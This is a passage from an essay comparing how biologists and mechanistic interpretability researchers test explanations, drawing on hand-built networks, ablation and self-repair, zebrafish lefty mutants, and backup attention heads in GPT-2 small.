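A hand-built neural network faces few of these obstacles. Its builder can set every weight exactly, nothing else competes for its components, and it gives the same output each time. With enough neurons, it can approximate almost any function, although some designs have limits, and a single attention head cannot carry out the "A or B" rule. So a working network is generally weaker evidence for an explanation than a working cell. For example, the hand-built adders all reached 100% accuracy even though they used quite different methods.

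Researchers could make the test harder by adding noise to the activations or by forcing several variables to share the same dimensions. A strict size limit would not be enough, because the smallest hand-built adders are already much smaller than the trained ones. For a trained network, the closest equivalent to the demands of a living cell is that training has to be able to find the weights. Researchers could therefore start training from the hand-built weights and see whether the mechanism survives. If training quickly replaced it, that would be evidence that training does not produce such a mechanism, but it would not be conclusive, because the original network started from different weights.

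Although a successful build is more impressive in a cell, a failed one is easier to interpret in a network. In a cell, the cause might be the wrong principle, the wrong amount of a protein or the order of two genes, and it can take years to find out which. In a network, the builder can inspect every activation and locate the first step that goes wrong.

The claims also differ in generality. The repressilator tested whether delayed negative feedback can make a cell oscillate, and one working example is enough for a claim this general. *Searching for physical principles of morphogenesis* (Claussen, Brauns and Streichan, 2025) proposes more work of this kind, in which researchers build minimal systems to investigate general principles and don't judge them mainly by how closely they resemble an embryo. An explanation in mechanistic interpretability is usually about one trained network, so it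 is more like a claim about how a particular embryo develops, which biologists agree they cannot settle by building something else. Interpretability researchers therefore have to compare a hand-built network with the original, as *Curve Circuits* did.

### Access to the parts

The helicopter argument is also weaker for neural networks because an interpretability researcher can disable everything outside a proposed circuit. If the circuit leaves out a necessary part, the equivalent of the tail rotor, performance would drop. A biologist could not expect a cell to live after removing every gene outside a proposed mechanism. Construction is still useful for checking what the parts do.

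Researchers can also read a network's weights, disable one component without changing any other, and run the same input again with the component restored. Methods for disabling genes are less precise. Before Rogers and colleagues made their mutants, biologists had blocked production of the zebrafish's Lefty proteins with morpholinos, synthetic molecules designed to stop a cell from making a chosen protein. Those embryos died within 24 hours, whereas the mutants, which lacked both Lefty genes, lived longer.

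Genetic compensation could have explained the difference. An organism with a damaged gene sometimes compensates by changing the activity of other genes, and a temporary block may not trigger the same response. If this was why the mutants lived longer, the morpholino results reflected Lefty's function more accurately than the mutants did. Rogers and colleagues tested this by injecting the morpholinos into mutants that had no working Lefty. A morpholino that blocked only Lefty would have had no further effect on them, but these embryos also died within 24 hours, so the morpholinos must have been damaging something else.

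Ablation in a network avoids this error because the experimenter knows exactly which activations have changed, but the replacement value can still disrupt later layers.

Self-repair is the closest counterpart in a network to genetic compensation, and both can make an important part look dispensable. But an organism compensates by changing which genes are active, sometimes over its whole development, while a network's weights stay fixed during an ablation, so any backup must already be present in them. The researcher can also hold every later component at its original value, whereas a biologist has no practical way to hold every other gene in an embryo constant. Training the network further after an ablation would be a closer parallel, since the weights could then adapt to the loss.

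### Different parts that do the same job

In 2001 Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally drew attention to what they called degeneracy, the ability of structurally different parts to perform the same function. They distinguished it from redundancy, in which the parts are identical. The difference matters because degenerate parts may be interchangeable in one situation but not in another.

An experimenter who looked only at the overall shape of zebrafish embryos would have thought that the two *lefty* genes were equivalent. All 50 embryos without *lefty1* and all 46 without *lefty2* had a normal overall shape after one day, so either gene can compensate for the loss of the other at that stage. But only the loss of *lefty1* disturbed the left–right placement of the heart.

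The Backup Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small are a similar case in neural networks, since only half of them behave much like the heads they replace. The interchangeable circuits in Pythia models may be another, but researchers have tested them on only one copying task. The zebrafish result suggests testing these circuits on other tasks before treating them as equivalent.

Finding degenerate parts often requires removing several at once. This is easier in a neural network than in zebrafish, because testing another pair of attention heads means running the model again, while testing another pair of genes means breeding another line of mutants.

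Construction does not reveal degeneracy either. Sekine and colleagues used only one Lefty gene, and their cells still formed a pattern. That result would not lead a biologist to look for another *lefty* gene or to suspect that such a gene helps position the heart. Likewise, building a network with only the regular Name Mover Heads would not reveal the backup heads.
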